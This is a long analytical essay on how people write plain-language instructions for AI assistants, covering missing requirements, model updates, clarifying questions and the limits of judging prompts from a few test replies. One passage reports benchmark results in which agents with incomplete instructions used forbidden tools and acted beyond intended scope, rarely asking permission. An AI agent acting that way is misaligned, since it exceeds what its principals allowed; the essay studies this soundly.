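Lucchetti and colleagues then looked at what the prompts contained. For each problem, experienced teachers listed the pieces of information, or clues, that describe the intended behaviour. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

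One of the problems was to total a grocery bill and add sales tax. A student's first description covered the prices, the quantities and the tax, and the code failed. These were the examples on the screen:

| Groceries | Tax rate | Expected result | Result of the first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.43 | 7% | 15.44 | 15.4401 |
| 14.43 | 0% | 14.43 | 14.43 |
| 7.00 | 50% | 10.50 | 10.50 |

The student had not mentioned that bills stop at whole cents, which every shopper knows. After seeing the failure, the student added that a number with more than two decimal places should be shortened to two, and the code passed.

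Other students kept rewording a prompt that lacked a clue. Those who cycled back to a wrong result they had already seen went on to solve the problem 30% of the time, against 72% for the rest. Most edits within these cycles changed the phrasing and added no new clue. In 33 of the 44 cases in which a student got out of a cycle, the student added a new clue or more detail about an old one.

This evidence is good, but it isolates the cause less well than the vocabulary test. Lucchetti and colleagues did not add the missing clues to failed prompts and rerun them, and students who included every clue may also have written better prompts in other ways. The teachers chose the clues partly by looking at successful prompts, so some of the link between clues and success comes from how the clues were chosen. The 40% success rate also doesn't fit the researchers' summary that prompts with missing clues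 "almost always fail", although some of those successes came from prompts that listed the expected answers or from program names that gave the clue away. Still, the grocery bill and the students who got stuck support the same conclusion as the percentages.

People who have never programmed seem to find the task even harder. *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future* (Feldman and Anderson, 2024) compared them with the students in the earlier study. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) summarises that paper's result as even lower success, with vague prompts and limited technical vocabulary as the main barriers. The vocabulary barrier doesn't necessarily contradict Lucchetti and colleagues, since their students had at least met the standard terms in a course. Vocabulary probably matters less for the teacher than for anyone asking for code, because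 her instructions are about hints, pupils and algebra, and she knows the words for those better than most programmers do.

### Would a formal language have helped?

Defenders of plain language can reply that a formal language does not supply the missing decisions either. In the programmer's version of the homework helper, he notices that he left out the case of a right guess because the screen goes blank. But when a pupil types that her parents are splitting up, his code compares the message with 7 and, because they don't match, returns another hint about subtracting 5 from both sides. He gets no warning, and the reply is colder than the one a language model would probably have given her. Spreadsheet users also write in a formal notation, and according to Ko and colleagues, end-user programmers of that kind usually leave their requirements implicit.

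In the grocery bill task, "Shorten it to two decimal places" could mean rounding to the nearest cent or cutting off the extra digits. On a total of 15.447, the first gives 15.45 and the second 15.44, but both give the same result on all three of the student's examples. The code has to do one or the other, and it passed its tests without the student having to choose. Dijkstra's rules catch malformed text, and running code exposes some cases its author forgot, but neither catches a well-formed program that does the wrong thing in a case nobody considered.

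A more practical reply is that most of these people would never use a formal language. Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, notes that research on end-user programming has mostly tried to help non-experts learn enough code for their tasks, and that generative AI could make this unnecessary. The teacher was never going to write her helper in Python, so her prompt should be compared with having no helper, or with leaving her pupils to an unconfigured assistant. Wang and colleagues compared methods that non-programmers could use, and prompts scored higher on F1 than lists of phrases.

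This is a good reason to let people write instructions in plain language, but it does not answer the objection that they will overestimate what they have achieved. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (2026), a paper based on a panel of experts, makes a related distinction between access to AI-written software and control over it. More people can produce something that looks like a program, but fewer may be able to inspect, evaluate and maintain it. The paper predicts that expertise will shift towards specifying intent. This is a forecast about software, not a measurement, but the teacher's position is similar. She can produce a helper in an afternoon and still not know how it treats a pupil who is upset.

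### Finding out what one wants by looking at the output

A vague first prompt can be a sensible way to begin, because people often discover what they want by seeing what they get. The student with the grocery bill noticed the missing rule about cents only after seeing 15.4401 instead of 15.44. The teacher may likewise learn more about what she wants from a hint she dislikes than from an hour of planning.

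But the student had the expected result on the screen, whereas the teacher has to recognise a bad reply for herself. This can be hard even when the output is in plain English. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) had 16 people without expertise in AI use assistants built on GPT-4 for help with PowerPoint and Excel. The participants often followed wrong advice exactly, without noticing that it was wrong. The difficulty is even clearer with code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 32 beginning programming students struggled to understand what a model had written. The teacher is better off than either group because she knows algebra and can tell a good hint from a poor one. Her risk is closer to one that Subramonyam and colleagues describe, that people fixate on the first output they see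 and refine it without considering very different ones.

Dijkstra's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. A formal notation would not have made the teacher's decisions for her, and trying out the helper will prompt her to make some of them. But she can learn only from the replies she sees, and plain language lets her stop before she has thought about the other cases. In those cases the model determines the reply, and the harm depends on how closely that reply matches what she would have wanted.

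## The case that better models will work out what users leave unsaid

Optimists about prompting think language models are becoming like capable colleagues, who can work from an incomplete brief. On this view, the gaps in the teacher's instructions matter only because today's models fill them badly. A better model would use common sense to fill them or ask her, and she would never need to learn how to write a specification.

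Many people who write prompts already act on this view. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who start with a minimal prompt, expect the model to fill in the rest as a person would, and add an instruction whenever an output disappoints them. The paper also measures how often models meet that expectation.

### What models supply without instructions

The study covered three jobs that businesses give to language models: advising travellers, writing product descriptions for a shop, and explaining computer code. For each job, the researchers compiled 20 requirements that an assistant's owner could plausibly have. Some came from prompts already in use. A language model generated others, either by predicting how the assistant might fail or by processing the output of smaller models and listing what it lacked. Three people then marked the requirements they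 considered important, and the researchers kept those marked by at least one person.

Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements and omitted the rest, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. Three models answered 100 requests for each job: Meta's Llama 3.3, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem in text before answering. Automatic checkers tested whether each reply met each of the 20 requirements, stated or not. On a sample, their results matched a human reviewer's 95.6% of the time.

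Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of replies that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement.

| Omitted requirements | Cases in which the model met them at least 98% of the time |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
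| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Applying to every request | 53.2% |
| Applying only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Suggested by imagining failures | 40.0% |
| Suggested by reading faulty output | 21.5% |

Format requirements, such as opening with a summary, suit almost any request, and Yang and colleagues suspect that model makers have trained models to meet them. Conditional requirements cover cases that are harder to foresee. The 22.9% success rate for conditional requirements is probably too high, because the checkers counted a reply as a success whenever the condition did not apply.

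Models met about two thirds of the requirements in existing prompts without being told, so the people who wrote those prompts had mostly specified what they would have got anyway. Only 14.3% of the requirements were conditional, although models most often missed conditional requirements when prompts left them out.

This supports the optimistic view. Models can fill in a good part of what people leave out with common sense, or something that works like it, and o3-mini did so about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3. The support is weaker for requirements that depend on the situation.

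### A trip adviser and a visa

One of the existing prompts sets up a trip adviser that should give personalised recommendations in a friendly, casual tone, clarify ambiguous preferences, and not make bookings. Suppose the prompt's owner also wants every reply to open with a short overview and wants travellers to hear about visas, but states neither requirement in it. The overview is a format requirement that the study tested on code explanations, and the visa requirement was on the study's list for trip advisers.

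When a user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, the reply will probably open with an overview of the route, since chat models tend to write that way. If it didn't, the assistant's owner would notice on her first test and add a sentence to the prompt asking for one.

The visa reminder matters only if the traveller crosses a border and needs a visa, which depends on a passport the user hasn't mentioned. The model may include the reminder, but a change elsewhere in the prompt may remove it. Across prompts, success on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as success on a stated one. If the owner and her friends are American and she tests her adviser on weekends in Yosemite, every reply will look fine with or without the reminder, and a traveller at a check-in desk may be the first to discover that it's missing.

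Yang and colleagues calculate how many replies an owner would have to read to find such a gap. Let *r* be the share of requests to which the requirement applies, *v* the share of those in which the model violates it, and *n* the chance that the owner notices a violation. Each reply then reveals the gap with probability *rvn*, and the number of replies she needs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

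N = log(0.05) / log(1 − *rvn*).

If one request in five involves a visa, the model fails to mention it in half of those cases, and the owner notices every omission, then *rvn* is 0.1 and N is 28.4, so she has to read 29 replies. If she notices only half of the omissions, she has to read 59. The formula assumes that her test requests resemble the ones real travellers will send, which is optimistic because she makes them up herself.

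### Better models that lose a behaviour

A model can improve overall and still stop doing something a particular owner relied on. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Updates lowered performance on a requirement in 22.9% of cases and otherwise left it unchanged or improved it. For unstated requirements, performance fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, nearly twice the rate for stated ones.

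One update to GPT-4o made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim when nobody had asked for skimmable text, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. The two versions came out less than three months apart under the same product name.

An assistant usually has more than one unstated requirement, so the chance that an update causes at least one large fall is usually higher than 5.9%. If its owner relies on ten, and each independently has a 5.9% chance of a large fall, the chance of at least one is 46%. This is only a rough guide, because the falls probably aren't independent.

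The difference seems to arise because better instruction-following helps models meet stated requirements. An unstated requirement depends on the model's default behaviour, which its maker may change for reasons unrelated to trip advisers. The owner can't tell from a good reply whether it came from her instructions or from a default. This weakens the optimistic view even where models fill the gaps well, because she would have to check those gaps again after every update.

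All of these models are now old. Yang and colleagues later repeated the analysis on two more jobs, health advice and lesson planning, and report that the pattern held there and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025. On the two new jobs, only 25.1% of the unstated requirements were ones that models almost always met. One lesson-planning requirement was a backup plan in case the classroom technology failed, which a teacher might think of only after a projector had broken down.

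### Why not state everything

An owner who can't rely on defaults can write every requirement into the prompt, but models meet each requirement less often when the prompt states many. When a prompt stated only one, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 did so 79.7% of the time. If failures were independent, a model with an 85% rate would meet all 19 requirements in fewer than one reply in 20. At 98.7%, it would do so in about 78% of replies.

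Some requirements conflict. In 11.4% of pairs of requirements, stating one lowered success on the other by more than five points. Asking for explanations that a person with little coding knowledge could follow, for instance, made it harder to get a description of the code's error handling. The teacher's limit of 60 words might conflict with her other instructions in the same way. But many of the large drops had no obvious conflict to explain them. With 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3 points, and Llama 3.3's success at mentioning transport options dropped by 63.9.

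So it can be right to leave out requirements that the model meets anyway. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. Given prompts with 19 requirements for Llama 3.3, it dropped more than half of them. The prompts became over 40% shorter, and average success across all the requirements, including the dropped ones, rose by 3.8 points. But the program needed an automatic checker for every requirement. Someone without checkers has to think of the requirements herself and then guess which ones are redundant.

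### Do stronger models get by with poorer prompts?

There is some evidence that better models do work out what users leave unsaid. *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at Delft University of Technology in which 226 engineering master's students, most of whom could probably program, wrote prompts to steer a robot across a grid. In the first task, the robot had to visit three checkpoints in any order on a grid of 91 cells, 18 of them blocked. The students, mostly in pairs, wrote one prompt for a non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and one for a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Software checked the planned routes for collisions and other illegal moves. Of the prompts for the non-reasoning model, 18.7% produced a faultless route, compared with 55.7% of those for the reasoning model.

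The students got better routes from the reasoning model even though they generally gave it less help. Only 18.7% of their prompts for it dictated the route step by step, compared with nearly half of those for the non-reasoning model. In trials before the workshop, the researchers gave both models just a bare description of the task. The non-reasoning model kept making illegal moves, while the reasoning model often found a perfect route. The comparison doesn't isolate what reasoning contributes, however, because Flash-Lite is also smaller and cheaper than the other model.

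This tolerance had limits. In the second task, the robot had to visit the checkpoints in a set order without entering any cell twice, and only 30.7% of prompts for the reasoning model succeeded. In the last task, which had a fourth checkpoint, 21.6% succeeded. In the researchers' trials of that task, a prompt that only described the problem averaged 355 points out of 1,000, and adding hints about which side to approach the first two checkpoints from raised the average to 650. A stronger model can solve easy problems without guidance, but people then give it harder ones.

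The workshop also offers weaker evidence that unnecessary detail can do harm. In the second task, prompts that added demands the task didn't need, such as a route with as few changes as possible, tended to produce more illegal moves. The correlation was weak (0.196) and barely passed the usual test of significance, which about two of the 44 correlations Zhang and colleagues calculated would pass by chance alone. Useful detail had a clearer effect. Step-by-step directions were associated with fewer errors for the non-reasoning model, as were broad hints for the reasoning model in the hardest task.

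But the main thing the students left out was the route. A fixed system prompt already gave both models the map and the rules of movement, so the reasoning model could work out a route, and whether a route is faultless doesn't depend on who asked for it. The teacher, however, has left out whether her helper should confirm a correct answer, and a model can't work that out however long it reasons.

Tests of 2026 models on omitted requirements are less encouraging. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests that looked simple but each had an unstated requirement, for example about privacy or accessibility. An agent could discover the requirement by exploring its simulated environment. The best model passed only 48.3% of the scenarios. A careful assistant could have met these requirements, so better models could score higher.

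*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions on a folder, with complete and incomplete instructions. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as what the agent may open or change) were vague or missing. Five models, including two variants of GPT-5.6 and two of DeepSeek V4, ran each version. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and kept to all the intended constraints, including any missing from its instructions.

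| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the constraints were missing, agents finished just as often, but no run succeeded. Someone who saw only the finished work would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Similarly, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that vague instructions led agents to act on the wrong target or beyond the intended scope.

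Huang and colleagues put forbidden tools within the agents' reach and then removed the prohibition, so a sensible human might have used them too. The zero is therefore weak evidence about common sense, but it does show that current models don't recover a rule that its author left out.

The two GPT-5.6 models were the best of the five when instructions were complete, but the worst on average across the six incomplete versions. If more capable models automatically coped better with poor instructions, these two should have kept their lead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) similarly reports that, among agents that research a question and write a report, those with higher scores on complete questions generally lost more points when the questions were badly underspecified. Higher scorers had more points to lose, which explains part of this pattern.

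### Asking instead of guessing

A model that can't work out what a user wants could ask, as a colleague would. The user then has to recognise and supply only one missing detail at a time, which is easier than foreseeing all of them. For this to work, the model has to notice that something is missing, ask about it, and use the answer well.

Models have had trouble with the last of these. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions for six kinds of task, including coding and arithmetic, into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, since he gains only 12 an hour. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers before then will get three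 hours.

The conversation continued until the model got the answer right or the pieces ran out, so a wrong early answer did not count against a model that later corrected it. Even so, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Listing all the pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording was not the main cause. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest. A small part of the drop came from lost ability and the larger part from unreliability, as the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier answers even after the user had supplied the facts. In a follow-up with two models, splitting an instruction into just two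 pieces caused the same problem.

Newer models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. This is a short news item about unpublished figures, but it suggests that models are improving slowly in general and faster on code.

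There are also reasons to think the loss can be fixed. Repeating the whole instruction at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it had the whole instruction from the start. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a breakdown between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They had a second model rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a gradually revealed task as they would to a complete one, and these models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. If larger models respond as well to such training, they may overcome most of this loss fairly soon.

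Noticing the gap is probably the harder part. As *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out, a request with two possible meanings contains both of them, but an omission leaves no trace in the text. The model can assume a value and answer with confidence. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested whether disagreement between repeated answers could serve as a warning. Models wrote ten programs for each of a series of basic programming tasks with details removed. All ten behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the task set. In those cases, the model had settled on one reading of a vague request, and nothing alerted it or the user to the others.

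In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents given incomplete instructions seldom asked for information or permission. The researchers ran each model in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools). Agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so how often an agent asks may depend on product design as much as on the model's ability.

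Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assuming that every agent that asked would have done as well as with complete instructions. On this estimate, the success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing and from 19.4% to 29.1% when the context is missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when the constraints are missing. An agent can hardly fail to notice that it has no goal, but it can proceed without noticing that a constraint is missing. The estimates are probably too high, because the models tested by Laban and colleagues made poor use of information that arrived late.

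Questions also return to the user the tiring work of deciding what she wants. The trip adviser's owner had 20 plausible requirements. If models meet about eight of them by default, a model that asked about all 20 would waste eight questions, and one that asked about too few would miss the one about visas. Few people would answer 20 questions before planning a holiday, though an owner who expects thousands of users might think it worth the time.

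Custom assistants have a further difficulty because the person in the conversation may not be able to answer the model's question. The homework helper can ask a pupil which exercise she is on, but it can't usefully ask her whether it may confirm that x is 7, because she will say yes. Only the teacher can decide that, and she isn't in the conversation. The model would have to ask the teacher while she was writing the instructions, before any pupil had sent the message that raised the question.

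### What can be inferred and what cannot

Whether better models will fill in what a user leaves out depends on where the missing information is. Some of it consists of expectations that nearly everyone shares, such as working links and a reply that starts with the main point, and a model can learn these in training. The 70.7% figure for format requirements suggests that models had already learned many of them by 2024, and there is no obvious reason why progress should stop.

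Other information is specific to the case but recorded somewhere. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined requests that came with background text. It traced 95.5% of the conditions for a good answer to that text, but only 23.3% followed from the request alone. In ordinary use, models often missed the conditions that didn't follow from the request. When a prompt explicitly told a model to extract the conditions, it recovered 94.4% of a held-out set, so the model had the ability but didn't use it reliably. A model with access to the school's behaviour policy and the teacher's old worksheets could learn a good deal about the helper she has in mind, and training may well make models consult such material unasked.

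A third kind of information is a person's own priorities, on matters where reasonable people differ and there is no record of what this person prefers. In the comment-filter study by Wang and colleagues, for example, a model that predicted the majority's taste perfectly but had no information about the individual would have been wrong for at least a quarter of the people on half the comments. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, because the missing fact is about the person. She has to reveal it by stating it, by answering a question, or through earlier choices that the model can see.

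Even a user's earlier choices won't help a model work out what she wants if she has never decided the matter, as with the teacher and correct answers. The model can suggest a sensible policy, and she may be glad to accept it, but the model will then have made the decision for her.

Leaving out preferences doesn't always make the result much worse, however. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, when one key detail was removed from a research question, the agent's report often covered less of the needed information. Removing the user's preferences usually had a smaller effect, and the difference was often not statistically significant. This is probably because a research report is mostly about facts, so a reader who would have preferred a different emphasis still gets most of what she needs. Preferences matter more for a comment filter or a homework helper, where they make up most of the task.

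### What would settle the matter

The existing studies can't settle how far the optimistic view extends to personal priorities, because their requirements came from researchers, models and public prompts. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues included users in their studies. A decisive experiment would recruit people who have no experience designing prompts and want an assistant for a purpose of their own. They would write their instructions, then choose between pairs of replies in a few dozen situations that the instructions don't mention. A week later they would choose again, to measure how consistent their choices are.

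The researchers would then run the unedited instructions on successive generations of models, scoring situations where nearly everyone chose the same reply separately from those where people were divided. Most people on either side would expect newer models to do well on the first group, but they disagree about the second. If newer models matched each person's choices almost as often as she repeated them herself, they would be picking up her priorities from slight hints in what she wrote, and the optimists would be right that incomplete instructions are a temporary problem. If the models' scores rose only to the level reached by always picking the majority's choice, and stayed there for several generations, the remaining errors would come from incomplete specification, which better models don't fix.

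A third outcome seems at least as likely. Scores on the divided situations could stay flat until the model also has access to the person's files and past decisions, and then rise. Users would write less in that case, but they would have to decide what to share with the model and to check its inferences about them.

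## Judging instructions from one or two trials

An author who can't tell which gaps in her instructions a model will fill can test them and read the replies. How much she learns depends on how many replies she reads and how she generalizes to the ones she hasn't seen. In the best-known study of non-experts writing prompts, people often drew conclusions from a single reply.

### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

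Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built BotDesigner, a tool for building chatbots from prompts without writing code, and watched ten people use it. Most could program, but they were new to designing prompts. Each spent up to an hour improving a chatbot that guided a cook through a recipe. The chatbot ran on a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

Participants could edit the instructions and then chat with the bot to see what had changed. BotDesigner also let them re-test earlier errors to check whether an edit had fixed them. Re-testing is useful because any sentence in a prompt can affect any reply. If someone adds "be encouraging" to fix a curt tone, the bot may start praising the cook when it should warn her that the butter is burning. Programmers rerun old tests after each change to catch regressions of this kind.

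The participants hardly used the re-testing tool. They explored prompts opportunistically, and most declared success once the bot had given one good reply. Some gave up on an instruction after it failed on its first trial. Both are overgeneralization. Most participants could program, so they had probably met the idea of testing before.

Suppose a participant tells the bot to make sure the cook has every ingredient before starting. She opens a new conversation, says hello, and the bot asks whether she has eggs. The instruction seems to work, so she moves on to the next fault, having tested it only as a cook who begins by saying hello. If a cook begins by saying that the onions are already frying, the bot may skip the question, or it may ask about every ingredient while the onions burn.

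The participants also wrote to the bot as if to a person, telling it what to do and avoiding examples of what to say, even after they had seen examples work. This is sensible between people. A manager who wants a new receptionist to sound warmer doesn't usually hand over a script. But a language model continues a text, so a sample dialogue is often the most direct way to show it what to write, and this was especially true of models from 2022. The reluctance to give examples may depend partly on the software. Many of the students who built comment filters for Wang and colleagues pasted in examples, but their tool had a place for them.

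Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues name expectations from instructing other people and the tendency to overgeneralize as two barriers to writing good prompts. The first may help cause the second. One trial is often enough to judge what a person can do. A receptionist who transfers a call correctly today can do it again tomorrow, and one who can't speak French won't have learned it by the end of the week. Someone who judges a model by the same standard will test too little and give up too soon. This explanation is a conjecture, but later experiments on how people judge AI lend it some support.

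### How far the study reaches

A study of ten people can show that a habit exists, but it is too small to show how common the habit is. If seven of ten participants do something, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In this study, most participants could program, and people who can't may behave differently.

An interviewer sat with the participants and gave hints, which probably led to better prompts than the participants would have written alone. The hints may also have led to less testing, because people can expect an expert sitting with them to point out problems. The chatbot wasn't the participants' own and no cook was going to depend on it, so they had little reason to spend the hour checking it carefully. Educators who build chatbots for their own students have more at stake, so studies of them are a better guide to what people do when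 the result matters.

GPT-3 in 2022 followed instructions much less reliably than current models do, so a good reply today is more likely to be typical. People probably also see fewer of the early failures that made some participants give up. But the rarer a failure is, the less likely one or two trials are to reveal it.

Nguyen and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 120 beginning programmers, but software judged every result for them. So the experiment doesn't show how soon people stop testing when they must judge the results themselves.

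### What a run of good replies can show

Let *p* be the share of replies in which an instruction fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* good replies in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An author can ask how large *p* could be before such a run would become a one-in-twenty event. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It comes from the same calculation used to find how many replies the trip adviser's owner should read (29), solved for the failure rate instead.

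| Good replies in a row, with no failures | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For long runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so an author has to read about twice as many replies to halve it.

The bound is pessimistic because it leaves out everything the author knew beforehand. If half the instructions she writes work 95% of the time and the other half work 30% of the time, a new instruction has a 50% chance of being a poor one before any test. One good reply cuts that chance to 24%, two cut it to 9%, and three to 3%. A few trials can therefore expose an instruction that mostly fails, and the BotDesigner participants did learn something from a single reply. But an instruction that fails one time in ten, which is a lot for an assistant that answers hundreds of people, will pass three trials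 73% of the time.

How much one good reply shows also depends on the instruction. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models almost always met a requirement when it was the only one in the prompt, so an author who states one plain requirement and sees one good reply will usually be right to move on. One good reply is weaker evidence when the prompt states many requirements. It is also little evidence that the model will follow a requirement that applies only under some condition, unless the test happened to meet that condition.

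Retrying makes an unreliable instruction look reliable. If an instruction works 30% of the time, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working at least once in five tries. Most people change a few words after each failure and stop at the first success. Even if none of the changes makes any difference, they still have an 83% chance of a success within five tries, and they will naturally credit the last change. Someone who concludes in this way that capital letters or the word "must" make the bot comply may keep using them in every prompt she writes.

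Comparing two wordings with one trial each is not much better. Suppose the old wording works 60% of the time and the new one 80%. In 56% of such comparisons, both work or both fail, and the author learns nothing about which is better. Only the new wording works in 32% of them, and only the old one in 12%. So when the results differ, they favor the worse wording more than a quarter of the time.

After a single failure, the instruction's success rate could still be as high as 95%. With the mixture of good and poor instructions above, though, one failure raises the chance that the instruction is a poor one from 50% to 93%, so dropping it would be reasonable. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model can't do the task. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) pointed out that a model would often fail at a task and then do it correctly after a slight rewording,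 and that a suitable wording often worked consistently across many instances of the task. For example, adding "think step by step" let models of the time solve whole categories of mathematics problems that they otherwise got wrong. Bowman also warned that a model may have memorised a particular example or strategy from its training text, so one correct result is not strong evidence that it can do the task in general.

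Exact wording probably matters less with current models than it did in 2023. But a failed instruction still doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, because the instruction may have left something out.

### Why an author's own tests mislead

These calculations treat each trial as a random draw from the messages that real users will send, but an author who makes up her own tests is not drawing at random. The teacher wrote her instructions with certain pupils and exercises in mind, and she thinks of the same ones when she tests the homework helper. If she forgot a situation when writing the rules, she will probably forget it when testing them. She will try an equation, a wrong guess and a question about football, but she is unlikely to pretend to be a thirteen-year-old whose parents are separating.

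Further tests of the same kind don't solve this. Suppose three quarters of pupils' messages are ordinary questions about exercises, which the helper handles well 99% of the time, and it handles the remaining quarter well only 40% of the time. Overall, it fails on about 16% of messages. If the teacher tests it on 30 ordinary questions, she has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If she sees none, then according to the table she could be confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10%. Testing another 300 ordinary questions would not correct this error, because the other quarter of messages would remain untested.

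She can send the same message ten times to find out how much the replies vary from run to run, or send ten different messages to learn something about how well the instructions cover different situations. Using different messages is usually more informative for an assistant that many people will use, but she may then miss a fault that appears in one run out of five, since she has tried each message only once.

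Editing the instructions also makes the tests less informative. Each time a reply disappoints her, the teacher changes the instructions until that message gets a good one. After an hour, the helper passes every test she has thought of, because she has fitted the instructions to those tests. Machine-learning researchers set aside examples that they never use while building a system, so that the final score measures how well it handles new ones, but few people who write prompts do this.

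She is also a poor judge of the replies, because she knows what she meant. If the helper asks, "What happens if you take 5 from both sides?", she recognises the first step of the solution and approves the hint. A pupil who doesn't know why anyone would take 5 from both sides may find it useless. She would probably learn more from testing ten messages that pupils sent last term, with one of those pupils reading the replies, than from testing a hundred of her own.

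### How people generalise from one answer to another

However many times an author tests an instruction, she has to infer how the model will behave in cases she hasn't tried. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make such inferences, using factual questions and puzzles rather than instructions. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people go from seeing one answer to forming a belief about another.

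In an online survey, respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 sets of test questions for language models, on subjects from chemistry and law to logic puzzles. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements.

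People generalised selectively, and most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change their beliefs. For example, they did not assume that a model able to answer a question about a television comedy could also do arithmetic. To find pairs that did change beliefs, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the answers so far and used it to choose most of the pairs for the next round. BERT could predict fairly well when people would generalise.

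Models don't always have the abilities that people infer. In one puzzle, footballers swap positions during a match. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out where Claire ended up, but failed on an almost identical puzzle about Alice. People who had seen the first answer understandably thought the model was more likely to get the second one right.

In a smaller comparison, limited to 585 judgements on chemistry questions and logic puzzles, people's predictions were more accurate when the answers came from other people than from models. This fits the idea that people judge models by rules of thumb that work for humans.

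Wrong answers also seem to change people's beliefs more often than right ones. When BERT estimated how respondents would react to 10,000 random pairs, the average chance of a changed belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One respondent explained a change by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

### How a better model can do worse

These inferences matter because people decide what to use a model for. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions in the same proportions. Vafa and colleagues instead define a model's human-deployed performance as

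Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible questions *x*. The term *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 if the model *f* answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The term *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of the model's work that consists of question *x*, once people have decided what the model is good for. A better model raises *t*, but it can also change *h* by tempting people to use it for questions it gets wrong.

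Their example has two models, both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who tries the first model soon sees that it can only do arithmetic and gives it nothing else. A user who sees the second do arithmetic and multivariable calculus assumes it can do all mathematics. If she gives it 100 questions of each kind, the results are as follows.

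| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Share right | 100% | 67% |

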